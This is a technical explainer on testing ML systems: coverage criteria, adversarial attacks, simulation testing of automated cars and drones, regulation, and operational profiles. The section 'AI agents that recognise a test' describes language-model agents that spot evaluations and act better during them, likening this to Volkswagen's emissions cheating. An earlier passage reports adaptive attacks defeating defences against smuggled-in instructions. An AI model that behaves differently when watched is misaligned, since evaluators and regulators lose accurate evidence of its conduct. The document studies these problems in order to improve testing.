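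Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, also distinguish coverage from fault-finding. They point out that in ordinary software, a single test that exposes a bug usually covers less code than a full suite that exposes none. But they mainly criticise NLC, a criterion from 2023 that avoids thresholds by measuring how much the neurons' values vary, separately and together. Under NLC, adding tests can reduce coverage. If two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding two more tests with the values 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

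NLC's developers fixed this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with 5 and −5 run first, the score ends at 62.5, and if they run last, it stays at 100. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested several coverage criteria, including a version of NLC, on five transformer language models. Coverage rose with the variety of the test texts, as it should, in 26 of 33 setups for one kind of variety and 30 of 33 for another. But adversarial texts raised coverage by only 0.32% more than texts with random noise, so coverage mostly reflected whether an input was new rather than whether it caused an error. Using coverage to guide test generation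 produced less than 5% more adversarial texts. The models included older ones such as BERT and GPT-2, and measuring coverage on the much larger models now in use would take far more computation.

Even a perfect measure of variety inside the network would miss what the network never learned. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) warns that high coverage may only mean that the tests share the biases of the training data. If the training images contain no wheelchairs, the network may have no neurons that respond to them, and tests without wheelchairs can still reach full coverage. Testers have to find such gaps by thinking about the world outside the network.

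### Combinations of conditions

Combinatorial testing starts from a list of factors in the world, such as the weather, the time of day and the type of road. With ten factors of five levels each, testing every combination would take 5^10, or 9,765,625, tests. Combinatorial testing requires only that every pair of levels from two different factors, such as heavy rain and a motorway, appears in at least one test.

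Each pair of factors has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of levels, and a test contains only one of them, so at least 25 tests are necessary. The number stays low because, with ten factors, each test covers one combination from each of the 45 pairs. For up to six factors with five levels, 25 tests are enough. With ten factors, some combinations have to be repeated, and in practice testers need a few dozen tests.

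This saving depends on failures involving at most two factors. Suppose a network fails to detect a lorry only when the lorry is white, the sun is low and the road is wet. If each of these three factors has five levels, there are 125 combinations. A suite of 40 tests can include at most 40 of them, so it will probably miss the failure. Covering every combination of levels for each group of three factors takes at least 125 tests, and for each group of four at least 625.

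In ordinary software, it is often reasonable to assume that a failure depends on only one or two conditions, because a bug may sit in a branch that only those conditions trigger. A neural network computes each output from thousands of numbers, so there is much less reason to assume this of its failures. Adversarial examples are an extreme case, since they can require small changes to thousands of pixel values at once.

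The method also assumes that one test can represent a whole combination of levels. But a network may get one picture of a motorway in heavy rain right and another wrong because of the colour of a lorry or the position of a shadow, so testing several pictures for each combination gives better evidence. A list of factors is still useful because people can read it, argue about it and notice what is missing, which they can't do with a list of neurons.

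*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes DeepCT, a tool that also applies the same idea inside networks by measuring how many combinations of neuron states within a layer the tests have reached. In the two-neuron network, the input (1, 0) covers only one of the four combinations of on and off. Covering the rest takes three more tests, such as (0, 1), (0, −1) and (−1, 0), and the first of these exposes the error that full neuron coverage missed. But a layer of 1,000 neurons has about two million such combinations for pairs of neurons alone, and many of them may be impossible to reach.

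### Attacks as tests

An attack is a test that searches for failures instead of sampling inputs. One counterexample disproves robustness, regardless of the tests' coverage or distribution.

A failed attack proves little, because a better one might succeed. Attacks therefore give an upper bound on the share of robust inputs, while proofs give a lower bound. Some inputs can remain undecided between the two, as in the CIFAR-10 tests by Chiu and colleagues. A developer who reports only the attack result reports the most favourable value the evidence allows.

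A defence can also defeat an attack without making the network more robust. Suppose the two-neuron network rounds its output to the nearest whole number, and the property is that the output never exceeds 1.9. A gradient search starts at (0.3, 0.1), where the rounded output is 1. Small changes to the input do not alter the rounded output, so the gradient is zero and the search stops because it has no direction to follow. But the input (1, 0) still gives 2, which violates the property.

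Evaluators distinguish between fixed attacks, chosen before the defence existed, and adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the defence. A fixed set of attacks is useful for comparing versions of a system, but developers can tune a defence until it passes, and real attackers can use attacks outside the set.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences meant to stop language models from following harmful or smuggled-in instructions. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but adaptive attacks succeeded against most of them more than 90% of the time. Passing the original tests was therefore very poor evidence of robustness. An adaptive evaluation that finds nothing is better evidence, but its strength depends on the evaluators' skill, time and access, so a report should state all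 three.

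## How simulation-based testing generates and runs scenarios

Testing a driving system requires a whole situation that develops over time, which engineers call a scenario. An attack on an image classifier changes a single input, but a car in traffic receives new sensor readings many times a second, and its steering and braking affect what its sensors pick up next.

The industry prefers to test self-driving cars by setting up difficult situations on purpose. Accidents are so rare that waiting for enough of these situations to come up by chance would take millions or billions of miles of driving, as Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. Engineers can set up the situations on a test track, but a simulator can run far more of them, and nobody gets hurt when the car fails.

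### From a sentence to a test case

Zhao and colleagues list four levels of detail at which engineers describe a scenario. The table describes a cut-in at each level, with car B moving into the lane of the automated car A. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Level | The cut-in at this level |
|---|---|
| Functional | A slower car in the next lane moves in front of the automated car |
| Abstract | Two cars, neighbouring lanes, same direction; B is ahead of A and slower; B changes into A's lane |
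| Logical | A's speed 20–35 m/s; B's speed 10–30 m/s; gap 5–60 m; B's sideways speed 0.5–2 m/s; B slower than A |
| Concrete | A's speed 25 m/s; B's speed 15 m/s; gap 15 m; B's sideways speed 1 m/s |

A functional scenario describes a situation in a sentence that people can discuss. An abstract scenario expresses the same content in fixed terms that a program can read, and a logical scenario adds a range for each parameter. Only a concrete scenario can run, because a simulator needs a value for every parameter. It becomes a test case once engineers attach pass/fail criteria.

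The functional scenarios come from experts or from recorded traffic. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) points out that experts can't think of every combination of circumstances, and that recordings help only if they contain traces of the relevant events. Traffic also changes, so a list that was complete when engineers wrote it may have gaps by the time the car is on the road.

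The operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the car is meant to work, limits the parameter ranges. The choice of parameters also affects which failures the tests can find. The logical scenario above has no parameter for the colour of car B or the height of the sun, so engineers can't use it to discover that the car overlooks white vehicles in low sunlight, however many concrete scenarios they run.

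### Running the cut-in

The simulator divides time into short steps, for example of a hundredth of a second, and repeats the same cycle at each one:

1. A sensor model computes what the cameras, radar and laser scanners would register from car A's position.
2. The driving system under test processes these readings and outputs steering and braking commands.
3. A vehicle model computes how car A responds to the commands on that road surface.
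4. Other models move car B and the remaining road users.
5. The simulator records distances and speeds, and checks for a collision.

Engineers can run only the software on an ordinary computer, or they can replace parts of this closed loop with real equipment, either by connecting the final on-board hardware to the simulator or by putting a complete car on a test bed and feeding it artificial signals. They can also skip the sensor model and give the driving software a list of nearby objects with their exact positions. This saves a lot of computation, but the test can't reveal failures to recognise objects.

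A common pass/fail measure is time to collision, the distance between two vehicles divided by the speed at which they are closing. In the concrete scenario it is 15/10 = 1.5 seconds. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) uses this measure to define which cut-ins a fully automated vehicle has to handle. The vehicle must avoid a collision if, once the other vehicle is more than 30 cm into the lane, the time to collision is above

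v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2.

Here v is the closing speed, β is the strongest braking (6 m/s² for most vehicles), ρ is the 0.1 seconds before braking starts, and τ is the 0.3 seconds the brakes take to reach full strength. For v = 10 m/s the limit is 1.08 seconds, so car A must avoid this collision. If the gap were 10 metres, the time to collision would be 1.0 seconds and the rule would not require car A to avoid the collision. The rule also assumes the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

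A car that brakes exactly as the formula assumes uses 10.8 of the 15 metres before it slows to car B's speed, so it passes with 4.2 metres to spare. If a simulator measured the 15 metres between the centres of two 4.5-metre cars, only 10.5 metres of free road would be left, and a car running the same software would hit car B. For this reason, Neurohr and colleagues warn that scenario formats have to be unambiguous. The EU rule measures the distance from the rear of the vehicle cutting in to the front of the automated one.

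Time to collision can also be misleading. Two cars travelling one metre apart at the same speed are in danger, but their closing speed is zero, so their time to collision is infinite. Neurohr and colleagues consider it unlikely that any single measure captures every kind of critical situation, and more elaborate measures take more computation.

### Recordings, grids and random draws

Recorded traffic is the most realistic source of concrete scenarios, but recorded road users can't react to the automated car. Suppose the human driver in a recording did not brake when another car cut in, and a third car was following closely behind. If the automated car takes that driver's place and brakes, the third car continues along its recorded path and hits it, and the simulator reports a collision that a real driver would probably have prevented. Engineers can avoid this by turning the recording into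 a logical scenario and letting models control the other cars, but those models have to be realistic.

A more systematic method is to track the tested situations on a coverage grid. The University of York's *Safe autonomous drones* describes a drone test with five yes/no factors, such as whether it is dark and whether a person is nearby, which give 32 situations. The test program picks situations at random, marks them off on the grid, and checks in simulation that the drone slows down near people and does not crash.

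A grid of yes/no factors is easy to complete, but speeds and distances are continuous, so engineers have to pick a few values from each range. Ten values for each of the four cut-in parameters give 10,000 scenarios, and failures can still occur between them. Suppose car A starts braking 0.3 seconds late and therefore needs 13.8 metres. A grid with gaps of 10, 15 and 20 metres misses the fault, because the car passes at 15 metres and the rule does not require it to avoid the collision at 10. A finer grid would find the fault but would also add many nearly identical tests.

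Random sampling can pick any values in the ranges, but it will usually miss a very rare failure, as random prompts do when testing a language model. Engineers can sample situations that are common in real traffic more often, but this requires knowing how common they are.

### Searching for failures

A search uses the result of each run to choose the next one. If a smaller gap brought the cars closer to a collision, the search tries an even smaller one. This method works when small changes in the parameters cause small changes in the result. Neurohr and colleagues doubt that engineers can assume this for cars that use machine learning to interpret sensor readings, since a minor change to an input can make such a system misclassify it. The system may fail at one particular angle of the sun but show no sign of trouble at neighbouring angles.

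Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way in which a system can fail. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Applied to the cut-in, it would work as follows:

1. Engineers assign probabilities to disturbances, such as how hard car B brakes and how far the radar misjudges its distance.
2. At each time step, the search chooses the disturbances and the simulator runs the driving system for that step.
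3. The search receives a score for each choice, the logarithm of its probability, so unlikely disturbances cost more.
4. A run that ends without a collision receives a large penalty, which is smaller if the cars came close.
5. After each batch of runs, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts its choices to raise the total score.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the collision with the best score is also the most probable one. Suppose car B can cause a crash in two ways over four steps. In the first, it brakes violently at one step, with probability 0.0001, and behaves normally at the other three, each with probability 0.9, which gives about 0.00007 for the whole sequence. In the second, it brakes slightly harder than usual at all four steps, each with probability 0.2, which gives 0.0016. The search ranks the second sequence higher because it is about 22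 times as likely. If the probabilities that the engineers supplied are inaccurate, the ranking may be wrong.

The method doesn't need access to the driving system's internals. Lee also describes a variant that compares two systems and looks for sequences in which only one of them fails. Engineers can use it after a software update to find situations that the old version handles but the new one does not.

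*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars. Deep reinforcement learning was more efficient than Monte Carlo tree search, an older technique that explores a tree of choices, and found failures that were more likely to occur. But the solver still had to start again for every initial position and speed. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) removed this need in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* and tested their version on a car approaching a pedestrian who is crossing the road.

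A search can achieve a high score without producing useful scenarios. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that the method tends to find the same kind of collision repeatedly, and to find collisions that no driver could avoid, such as a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car. When they added knowledge about driving to the score, the search found a larger and more varied set of failures.

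A collision found by a search is good evidence of a fault in the driving system if a competent driver could have avoided it and the disturbances are realistic. Engineers can replay it, look for the cause and repeat it on a test track. But the number of collisions found doesn't measure how often the system would fail in normal driving, because the search is designed to find collisions.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. The dangerous scenarios may form several separate regions, and Neurohr and colleagues question whether an optimisation algorithm will reliably reach all of them. A search also can't find a failure that depends on a factor outside its parameters or that the simulator does not reproduce. As with attacks on classifiers, the value of a failed search depends on the effort and skill that went into it.

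Adaptive stress testing also needs a sequence of decisions. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, note that nobody had extended it to models that process single images, such as one that finds a runway in a photograph. They instead use a statistical method that concentrates simulated landings where they are most informative, fits a simpler model to the results, and uses that model to estimate the probability of failure.

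### Covering every configuration of a drone mission

If a model of the world is simple enough, engineers can cover every scenario without running each one. *Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues, 2026) does this for a single drone on a fixed mission. It describes the drone, its mission and its surroundings as logical constraints, and leaves obstacle positions, the shape of no-fly zones and altitude limits as unknowns. An SMT solver then searches for values that make the mission fail.

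If the solver finds a solution, it returns a concrete scenario that specifies the surroundings and the drone's path. If it proves that no solution exists, the mission succeeds in every configuration that the model allows. Even three obstacles in a space of 20 × 20 × 10 cells can be arranged in about 10.7 billion ways, and simulating each arrangement for one second would take almost 340 years.

The guarantee assumes that the space and the numbers of obstacles and no-fly zones are bounded, and that the drone moves in discrete steps. The model covers position, battery level, obstacles, no-fly zones and altitude, but a real drone may also misjudge its position or meet a gust of wind. And if the model checks the drone's position only at each step, the drone could cross the corner of a no-fly zone between steps.

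As with the earlier proofs about controllers, the guarantee holds only for a model of the world much simpler than a good simulator's. The method would be a sensible way to check the mission plan, while simulation and test flights would check the drone that carries it out.

### Where the simulator and the road differ

A simulator can be wrong about what the sensors register, how the vehicle moves or how other people behave. In the concrete cut-in, car A passes in simulation with 4.2 metres to spare. The table shows how much room car A would need if the simulator were wrong about one of these things.

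| Difference on the road | Room that car A needs | Result with a 15 m gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 m | No collision |
| Recognising car B takes 0.5 s longer | 15.8 m | Collision |
| A slippery surface limits braking to 3 m/s² | 19.2 m | Collision |
| Car B brakes at 2 m/s² as it cuts in | 16.3 m | Collision |

Sensing is probably the hardest part to simulate when testing a learned system. Engineers can measure a car's braking on different surfaces and put the results into the vehicle model, but it is much harder to know which details of a camera image a neural network relies on. A simulated image may look realistic to a person and still lack a reflection or noise pattern that would change the network's output. The network may also fail on an artificial texture that no real road has.

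Missing a real hazard is a more serious error than producing a collision that happens only in the simulator, because it can kill someone rather than waste engineers' time. Zhao and colleagues suggest that measures of fidelity should account for this difference.

### A formal measure of fidelity

Researchers have measured fidelity by comparing individual simulated and real images, the system's outputs on them, or the overall statistics of simulated and real datasets. Zhao and colleagues propose a measure that is closer to what a safety assessor wants to know, which is whether the simulator gives the right failure rate. They call it risk estimation fidelity. If θ̂ˢ is the failure rate estimated from simulated scenarios and θ̂ʳ is the rate estimated from real ones, the simulator meets the standard when

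Pr(|θ̂ˢ − θ̂ʳ| < ε) > 1 − α.

The assessor chooses the tolerance ε and the allowed chance of error α. The difference between the two estimates comes from chance variation in the simulated sample, chance variation in the real sample, and the simulator's bias. More data reduces the first two, but only a better simulator reduces the bias.

Their worked example uses invented numbers. The car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios, a rate of 3.4%. The assessor wants 95% confidence that the simulated rate is within 2 percentage points of the real rate.

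| Simulator | Near misses | Rate | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2,000 runs | 45 | 2.25% | 83% |
| Original, 4,000 runs | 102 | 2.55% | 91% |
| Improved, 2,000 runs | 58 | 2.9% | Just over 95% |

In the example, the improved simulator passes. The assessors then run it 50,000 times, count 1,415 near misses, and get a 95% confidence interval of about 2.7% to 3.0% for the near-miss rate in the simulator. The 500 real scenarios are consistent with any real-world rate between about 1.8% and 5.0%, and more simulated runs do not narrow that range unless there is other evidence that the simulator is accurate.

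The measure works even less well for rare events. If a car has no crashes in 500 real scenarios and none in 2,000 simulated ones, both estimates are zero and the simulator appears perfect. A simulator in which crashes were impossible would get the same result. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that similar failure rates may come from completely different failures. They want assessors to combine the statistics with evidence about the physical models and how carefully the developers built them, but leave the method to future work.

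The measure is therefore more useful for rejecting a poor simulator than for approving a good one. Engineers can also use it to decide whether to collect more data or improve the simulator, since extra runs stop helping once the remaining difference is mostly bias.

### What regulators require of a simulator

The EU's 2022 regulation has a separate part on the credibility of simulators that manufacturers use to validate fully automated vehicles. The manufacturer has to supply a "simulation handbook" with evidence on several points:

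- It has to state what the simulator is for, which assumptions it makes and where its limits lie.
- It has to record the data behind the models, keep every version used for certification, and be able to trace each result to the version that produced it.
- It has to check the code for errors, estimate the numerical error, and identify the parameters that affect the results most.
- It has to compare the simulator with the real world on suitable measures, such as detection rates, speeds or time to collision, and justify the difference that it tolerates.
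- It has to estimate how uncertain the results are and add safety margins where necessary.

The last requirement could change whether a test counts as a pass. If engineers know the car's reaction time only to within 0.2 seconds, then at a closing speed of 10 m/s the remaining gap is uncertain by 2 metres. A simulated cut-in that ends with one metre to spare is therefore not a convincing pass.

The approval authority examines the documents and may run its own physical tests. The assessment defines an "envelope" within which the manufacturer may use the simulator as evidence. But the regulation gives no number for how closely the simulator must match reality, because the manufacturer sets that threshold. The authority also may not substitute its own judgement of the simulation team's expertise for the manufacturer's. An assessor can therefore find out exactly how a simulator was checked but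 has no common standard for deciding whether it is good enough.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026 but left the part on simulators unchanged. It mainly adds requirements for automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h.

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and any virtual test environment they use must meet "strict credibility criteria" (UN News, 2026). According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and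 pass/fail criteria.

A companion document, the draft UN Global Technical Regulation, combines simulation with track and road tests. A proposal of 10 June 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would have manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. The UN and EU approaches are similar, and both leave much of the argument to the manufacturer. This makes sense for a technology that changes quickly, but the quality of the evidence then depends heavily on how critically the authority reads it.

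### AI agents that recognise a test

Developers also use simulation to test AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. They build an imitation workplace with invented emails, files and colleagues, and give the agent a task. They may also give it an opportunity to misbehave, such as access to a password it has no permission to use. The tools return simulated results, so the agent can't do real damage.

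A driving system usually responds to a simulated car as it would to the same readings from a real one. But a language model may detect that a scenario is a test, for example because the company in it has an implausible name, the files contain only what the task requires, or the temptation is too convenient, and may behave differently as a result. Recent system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, describe signs of such detection, and it doesn't always decrease from one model to the next.

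Suppose an agent acts improperly in 2% of the tasks it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of the tests, 1,000 tests will produce about 2 improper actions instead of 20. Running 100,000 tests would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 0.2% rather than 2%. In Zhao and colleagues' terms, the error is a bias of the simulator, so only a more convincing simulation would reduce it.

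A system that behaves differently when tested can mislead a regulator, as Volkswagen's diesel cars showed in 2015. Their software recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Volkswagen's engineers programmed this deliberately, but a language model can learn to tell tests from real work during training without anyone intending it.

Evaluators can look in the model's written reasoning for comments about being tested, and compare its behaviour in runs with and without such comments. This check is partial, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Evaluators can also build tests from records of real work, which removes many of the clues that reveal a test. Searching for failures makes the problem harder, because a search tends to produce unusual situations, which a model is most likely to identify as tests.

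## The missing distribution of test cases

A simulator can run a million scenarios and count the failures. To turn that count into a failure rate for the road, engineers also need the operational profile, the probability distribution that describes how often each scenario occurs in use. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, define it for ordinary software as the probability that each possible input is selected in use. They add that a profile this detailed is often impossible to obtain, and that even a crude approximation takes considerable effort.

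### The probability of failure per scenario

In their 2025 paper on scenario-based testing, Zhao and colleagues use the profile to define the probability of failure per scenario:

θ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx.

Here x is a concrete scenario, such as a cut-in with a particular gap and speeds. I(x) is 1 if the system fails in that scenario and 0 otherwise, and Op(x) is the density of the operational profile at x. The integral runs over every scenario in the operational design domain, so θ is the probability that the system fails in a scenario drawn at random from the operational profile. A "failure" can be a crash, a near miss or any other event the assessor chooses.

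If engineers divide the domain into logical scenarios, the integral becomes a weighted sum:

θ = θ1Op1 + θ2Op2 + …

Each θi is the failure rate within one logical scenario, and each Opi is that scenario's share of use. Engineers can estimate the failure rates in a simulator, provided they know how common different speeds and gaps are within each logical scenario. They can't estimate the shares in a simulator, because those depend on real traffic.

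The operational design domain doesn't specify how often each condition occurs either. It might allow motorways, daylight, rain and speeds up to 110 km/h. Two regions can fit that description even if it rains during 2% of the driving in one and 20% in the other. Zhao and colleagues describe the domain as an operational profile without a distribution. Engineers can use the domain to rule out a scenario with snow, but not to decide how much a failure in rain should count.

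### How an unknown share changes the verdict

Suppose system A fails in 1% of rare, dangerous scenes and in 0.01% of all other scenes. If half of the test suite consists of rare scenes, A fails 0.505% of the tests. System B fails in 0.5% of the rare scenes and 0.02% of the others, so it fails 0.26% of the same tests. The table shows how often each system would fail in use.

| Share of rare scenes | System A | System B |
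|---|---|---|
| 50% (the test suite) | 0.505% | 0.260% |
| 5% | 0.060% | 0.044% |
| 2% | 0.030% | 0.030% |
| 0.1% | 0.011% | 0.020% |

B looks about twice as safe as A on the test suite, but if rare scenes make up 0.1% of use, B fails nearly twice as often as A. If the failure rate must stay below 0.015%, A is acceptable when rare scenes make up less than about 0.5% of use, and B is unacceptable whatever their share. Whether A is acceptable therefore depends on a share that nobody may have measured, and running the suite more times doesn't reveal it. Engineers who don't know the share can still report a system's failure rates on rare scenes and on other scenes separately, along with the range of shares for which the system meets the limit.

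The same calculation works for image classifiers. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) divides the input space into small cells, estimates the network's robustness in each and weights the results by the operational profile. This gives a probability of misclassification per input, which is closer to what a user wants to know than a list of local robustness results. But it requires a distribution over images, which is much harder to estimate than one over speeds and gaps. The paper demonstrates its tool only on simplified cases.

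### Testing rare cases more often

Engineers could avoid weights by drawing every test from the operational profile, but such random tests usually miss very rare failures. Importance sampling reduces the number of tests needed. Engineers draw scenarios from another distribution, q, in which dangerous cases are more common, and correct for this afterwards. If P is the operational profile and n is the number of tests, the estimated failure rate is

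(1/n) × the sum of P(x)/q(x) over all the tests that failed.

In the example, 100,000 tests of system A, split evenly, would produce about 500 failures in rare scenes and 5 in the others. If rare scenes make up 0.1% of use, each failure in a rare scene has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and each other failure has a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. The weighted total is about 11 per 100,000 tests, which gives the correct rate of 0.011%. Most of that total comes from five failures, so this split is a poor choice for estimating the rate, and a better q would put the tests where most of the real risk is.

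*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applies importance sampling to whole stretches of driving. Most of the time, the surrounding vehicles in the simulator behave like recorded human drivers, but at selected moments a neural network changes the probability that the most dangerous of them makes a hostile manoeuvre. The simulator picks actions every 0.1 seconds, so the weight of a run is the product of P/q over all its steps.

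The test used 400-metre runs on a two-lane highway. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took about 91,000 accelerated runs on average, while ordinary simulated traffic would have needed 190 million, about 2,100 times as many. The car crashed in 0.32% of the accelerated runs and 0.000016% of the ordinary ones, so each accelerated crash was weighted, on average, as about one twenty-thousandth of a crash. After weighting, the two estimates agreed within the precision of the experiment.

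They also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. They reached the same precision after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, instead of more than 20 million on each. This was a speed-up of the order of 100,000, but the track tests used a simplified traffic model because the full one would still have required too many laps. The car also received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio, so the crash rate is weak evidence of how well the car recognises other vehicles.

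### How a wrong distribution ruins the estimate

Feng and colleagues call their method unbiased, meaning that its expected result matches that of their simulated ordinary traffic. If the traffic model is wrong, the accelerated method will produce the same wrong answer with fewer runs. For example, if sudden cut-ins are ten times as common on real roads as in the model, the estimate will include only a tenth of the risk they cause. The model also covers only road geometry and moving objects, two of the six layers that engineers use to describe a scenario. It leaves out the weather, so the estimate can't include crashes that happen only in fog.

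Another error arises when q leaves out part of the region where the system fails. Mathematically, q must be above zero wherever a failure is possible in use, but Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) show in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that even this isn't enough in practice.

Their argument is easiest to follow with one variable. Let X be how far a neighbouring vehicle drifts from the centre of its lane, measured in standard deviations, with drift to the right positive. X follows a standard bell curve, and the car under test fails if X is at least 4 or at most −3. The true failure rate is about 0.138%, nearly all of it from drift to the left. Engineers who know only of the failures on the right might draw their tests from a bell curve centred on 4.

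With 10,000 tests they would get an estimate of about 0.0032%, which is more than 40 times too low. The standard error, calculated in the usual way, would be only about 2% of the estimate, so the result would look very precise. The chance that any given test lands in the failure region on the left is about one in a trillion. A test that did would have a weight of at least 485 million and would make the estimate far too high. The method is unbiased only because these huge but extremely unlikely overestimates balance the estimates that are too low.

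Feng and colleagues had a similar problem when training their network. When the network learned from runs it had generated itself, it could miss a type of crash and then never generate the runs that would have revealed it. This version underestimated the crash rate in their experiment, so they collected the training data with a fixed policy instead.

Arief and colleagues address this by estimating an upper limit on the failure rate. They train a classifier to mark out a region that contains every failure, then sample from all the important parts of that region. The guarantee assumes that any situation more extreme than a failure is also a failure. This is plausible for the gap between two cars, but much less so for a neural network that processes camera images.

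Importance sampling could in principle shorten real test drives too, if engineers chose difficult routes and corrected the results for that choice. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) found no published work that does this. A route has so many relevant properties, such as bends, weather and traffic, that its probability is very hard to model.

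### Where operational profiles come from

Recordings of ordinary driving are the most direct source for a distribution of driving test cases. Feng and colleagues built their full traffic model from two large recording programmes at the University of Michigan. They could not use the default driver models in the SUMO traffic simulator because its developers had designed those models never to crash. Other fields need a similar model. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), which deals with aviation, describes the standard approach as drawing inputs from a likelihood model of the operating environment.

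Crash records contain many dangerous situations that ordinary recordings lack, but they leave out the times when the same situation ended harmlessly. A list of 50 crashes after cut-ins on wet roads doesn't show whether there were 5,000 such cut-ins or 5 million. Arief and colleagues also point out that tests taken from crash databases contain information only about human drivers.

Logs from a fleet of cars can show how often each scenario occurs per hour. Betschinske and colleagues describe a method by de Gelder and colleagues that combines such frequencies with simulated responses to calculate the expected number of undesired events. De Gelder's team concluded that researchers still need to work out which scenario categories a complete assessment should include.

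All three sources are weakest for rare events. A recording of 100,000 km has a 90% chance of missing a situation that occurs once in a million kilometres. If the recording contains it once, the estimated frequency will be ten times too high. Engineers can try to calculate the frequency of a rare combination from the frequencies of its parts, but the parts are often related. If it rains during 5% of driving and the road is wet during 8%, multiplying the two gives 0.4% for both together. But rain makes roads wet, so the true figure is close to 5%.

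A profile may also be wrong for a new place. According to CCAT's *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* (2023), the traffic data for simulations at Mcity, one of the two test tracks, come from intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit. Drivers in Naples or Mumbai may leave very different gaps between vehicles. Neurohr and colleagues therefore want experts to justify why the data-collection sites represent the whole operational design domain. Even in one city, a profile becomes outdated as new roads open and roadworks move.

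The system can change the profile. A cautious car that leaves a large gap ahead gives other drivers more room to cut in. If human drivers experience one cut-in per 100 km and the automated car experiences three, a profile recorded from human drivers understates the risk from cut-ins by a factor of three. A software update that changes the gap changes the profile as well as the car's response, so engineers can't simply reuse the frequencies from the old version.

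Other road users may also adapt to automated cars. Pedestrians who notice that these cars always stop may start to step out in front of them. The surrounding vehicles in Feng and colleagues' simulator respond to the car under test, which is better than replaying fixed recordings. But they respond as drivers did when the recordings were made, and Neurohr and colleagues warn that automated vehicles could greatly change how people drive. Developers can't fully measure such changes before the cars are on the road, so they have to keep updating the profile after deployment.

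### Why an attacker has no fixed profile

An operational profile makes sense when the inputs do not depend on where the system fails. An attacker chooses inputs because they cause failures, so no fixed distribution describes them.

A failure rate of 8% under attack means that the attack found a violation near 8% of the test images. Future attacks may succeed more often, because attackers can concentrate on the vulnerable images. Multiplying the 8% by the current share of malicious inputs also doesn't give a stable failure rate, because that share may rise once people learn that the attack works.

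The difference affects which failures developers should repair first. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, argue that ordinary searches for adversarial examples can waste effort on inputs that are unrealistic or very rare in use. They propose searching for the adversarial examples most likely to occur in operation. This is sensible for accidental failures, but an attacker can deliberately choose inputs that rarely occur naturally.

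### Directed testing and testing drawn from use

Directed testing targets the places where engineers expect failures, so that developers can fix them. Operational testing draws tests from the operational profile and records the failures that occur. Most scenario-based testing is directed, while driving ordinary miles is a form of operational testing. Only operational testing estimates the failure rate directly, but it is less clear which of the two makes a system safer.

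Consider a system with a single fault that causes failures in a fraction q of use. After t operational tests and a repair if the fault appears, the expected failure rate is

q(1 − q)^t.

If a fault causes a failure in operation with probability q and is repaired when a test finds it, the expected probability of failure after t random tests drawn from operational use is q(1 − q)^t. For directed tests that each find the fault with probability d, it is q(1 − d)^t. Directed testing is better if d is larger than q, but d depends on how well the engineers guess where the fault is.

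Zhao and colleagues show that spreading directed tests evenly over the logical scenarios can make testing more or less effective. Suppose the engineers have 10,000 tests and 100 logical scenarios, and the fault affects 1% of the situations in only one scenario. Directed testing gives that scenario 100 tests, however common it is in use.

| The scenario's share of use | Chance that directed testing finds the fault | Chance that operational testing finds it |
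|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 63% | 10% |
| 1% | 63% | 63% |
| 20% | 63% | Almost 100% |

Directed testing works better than operational testing when the faulty scenario is rare, and worse when it is common. Engineers need at least a rough operational profile to know which case they are in.

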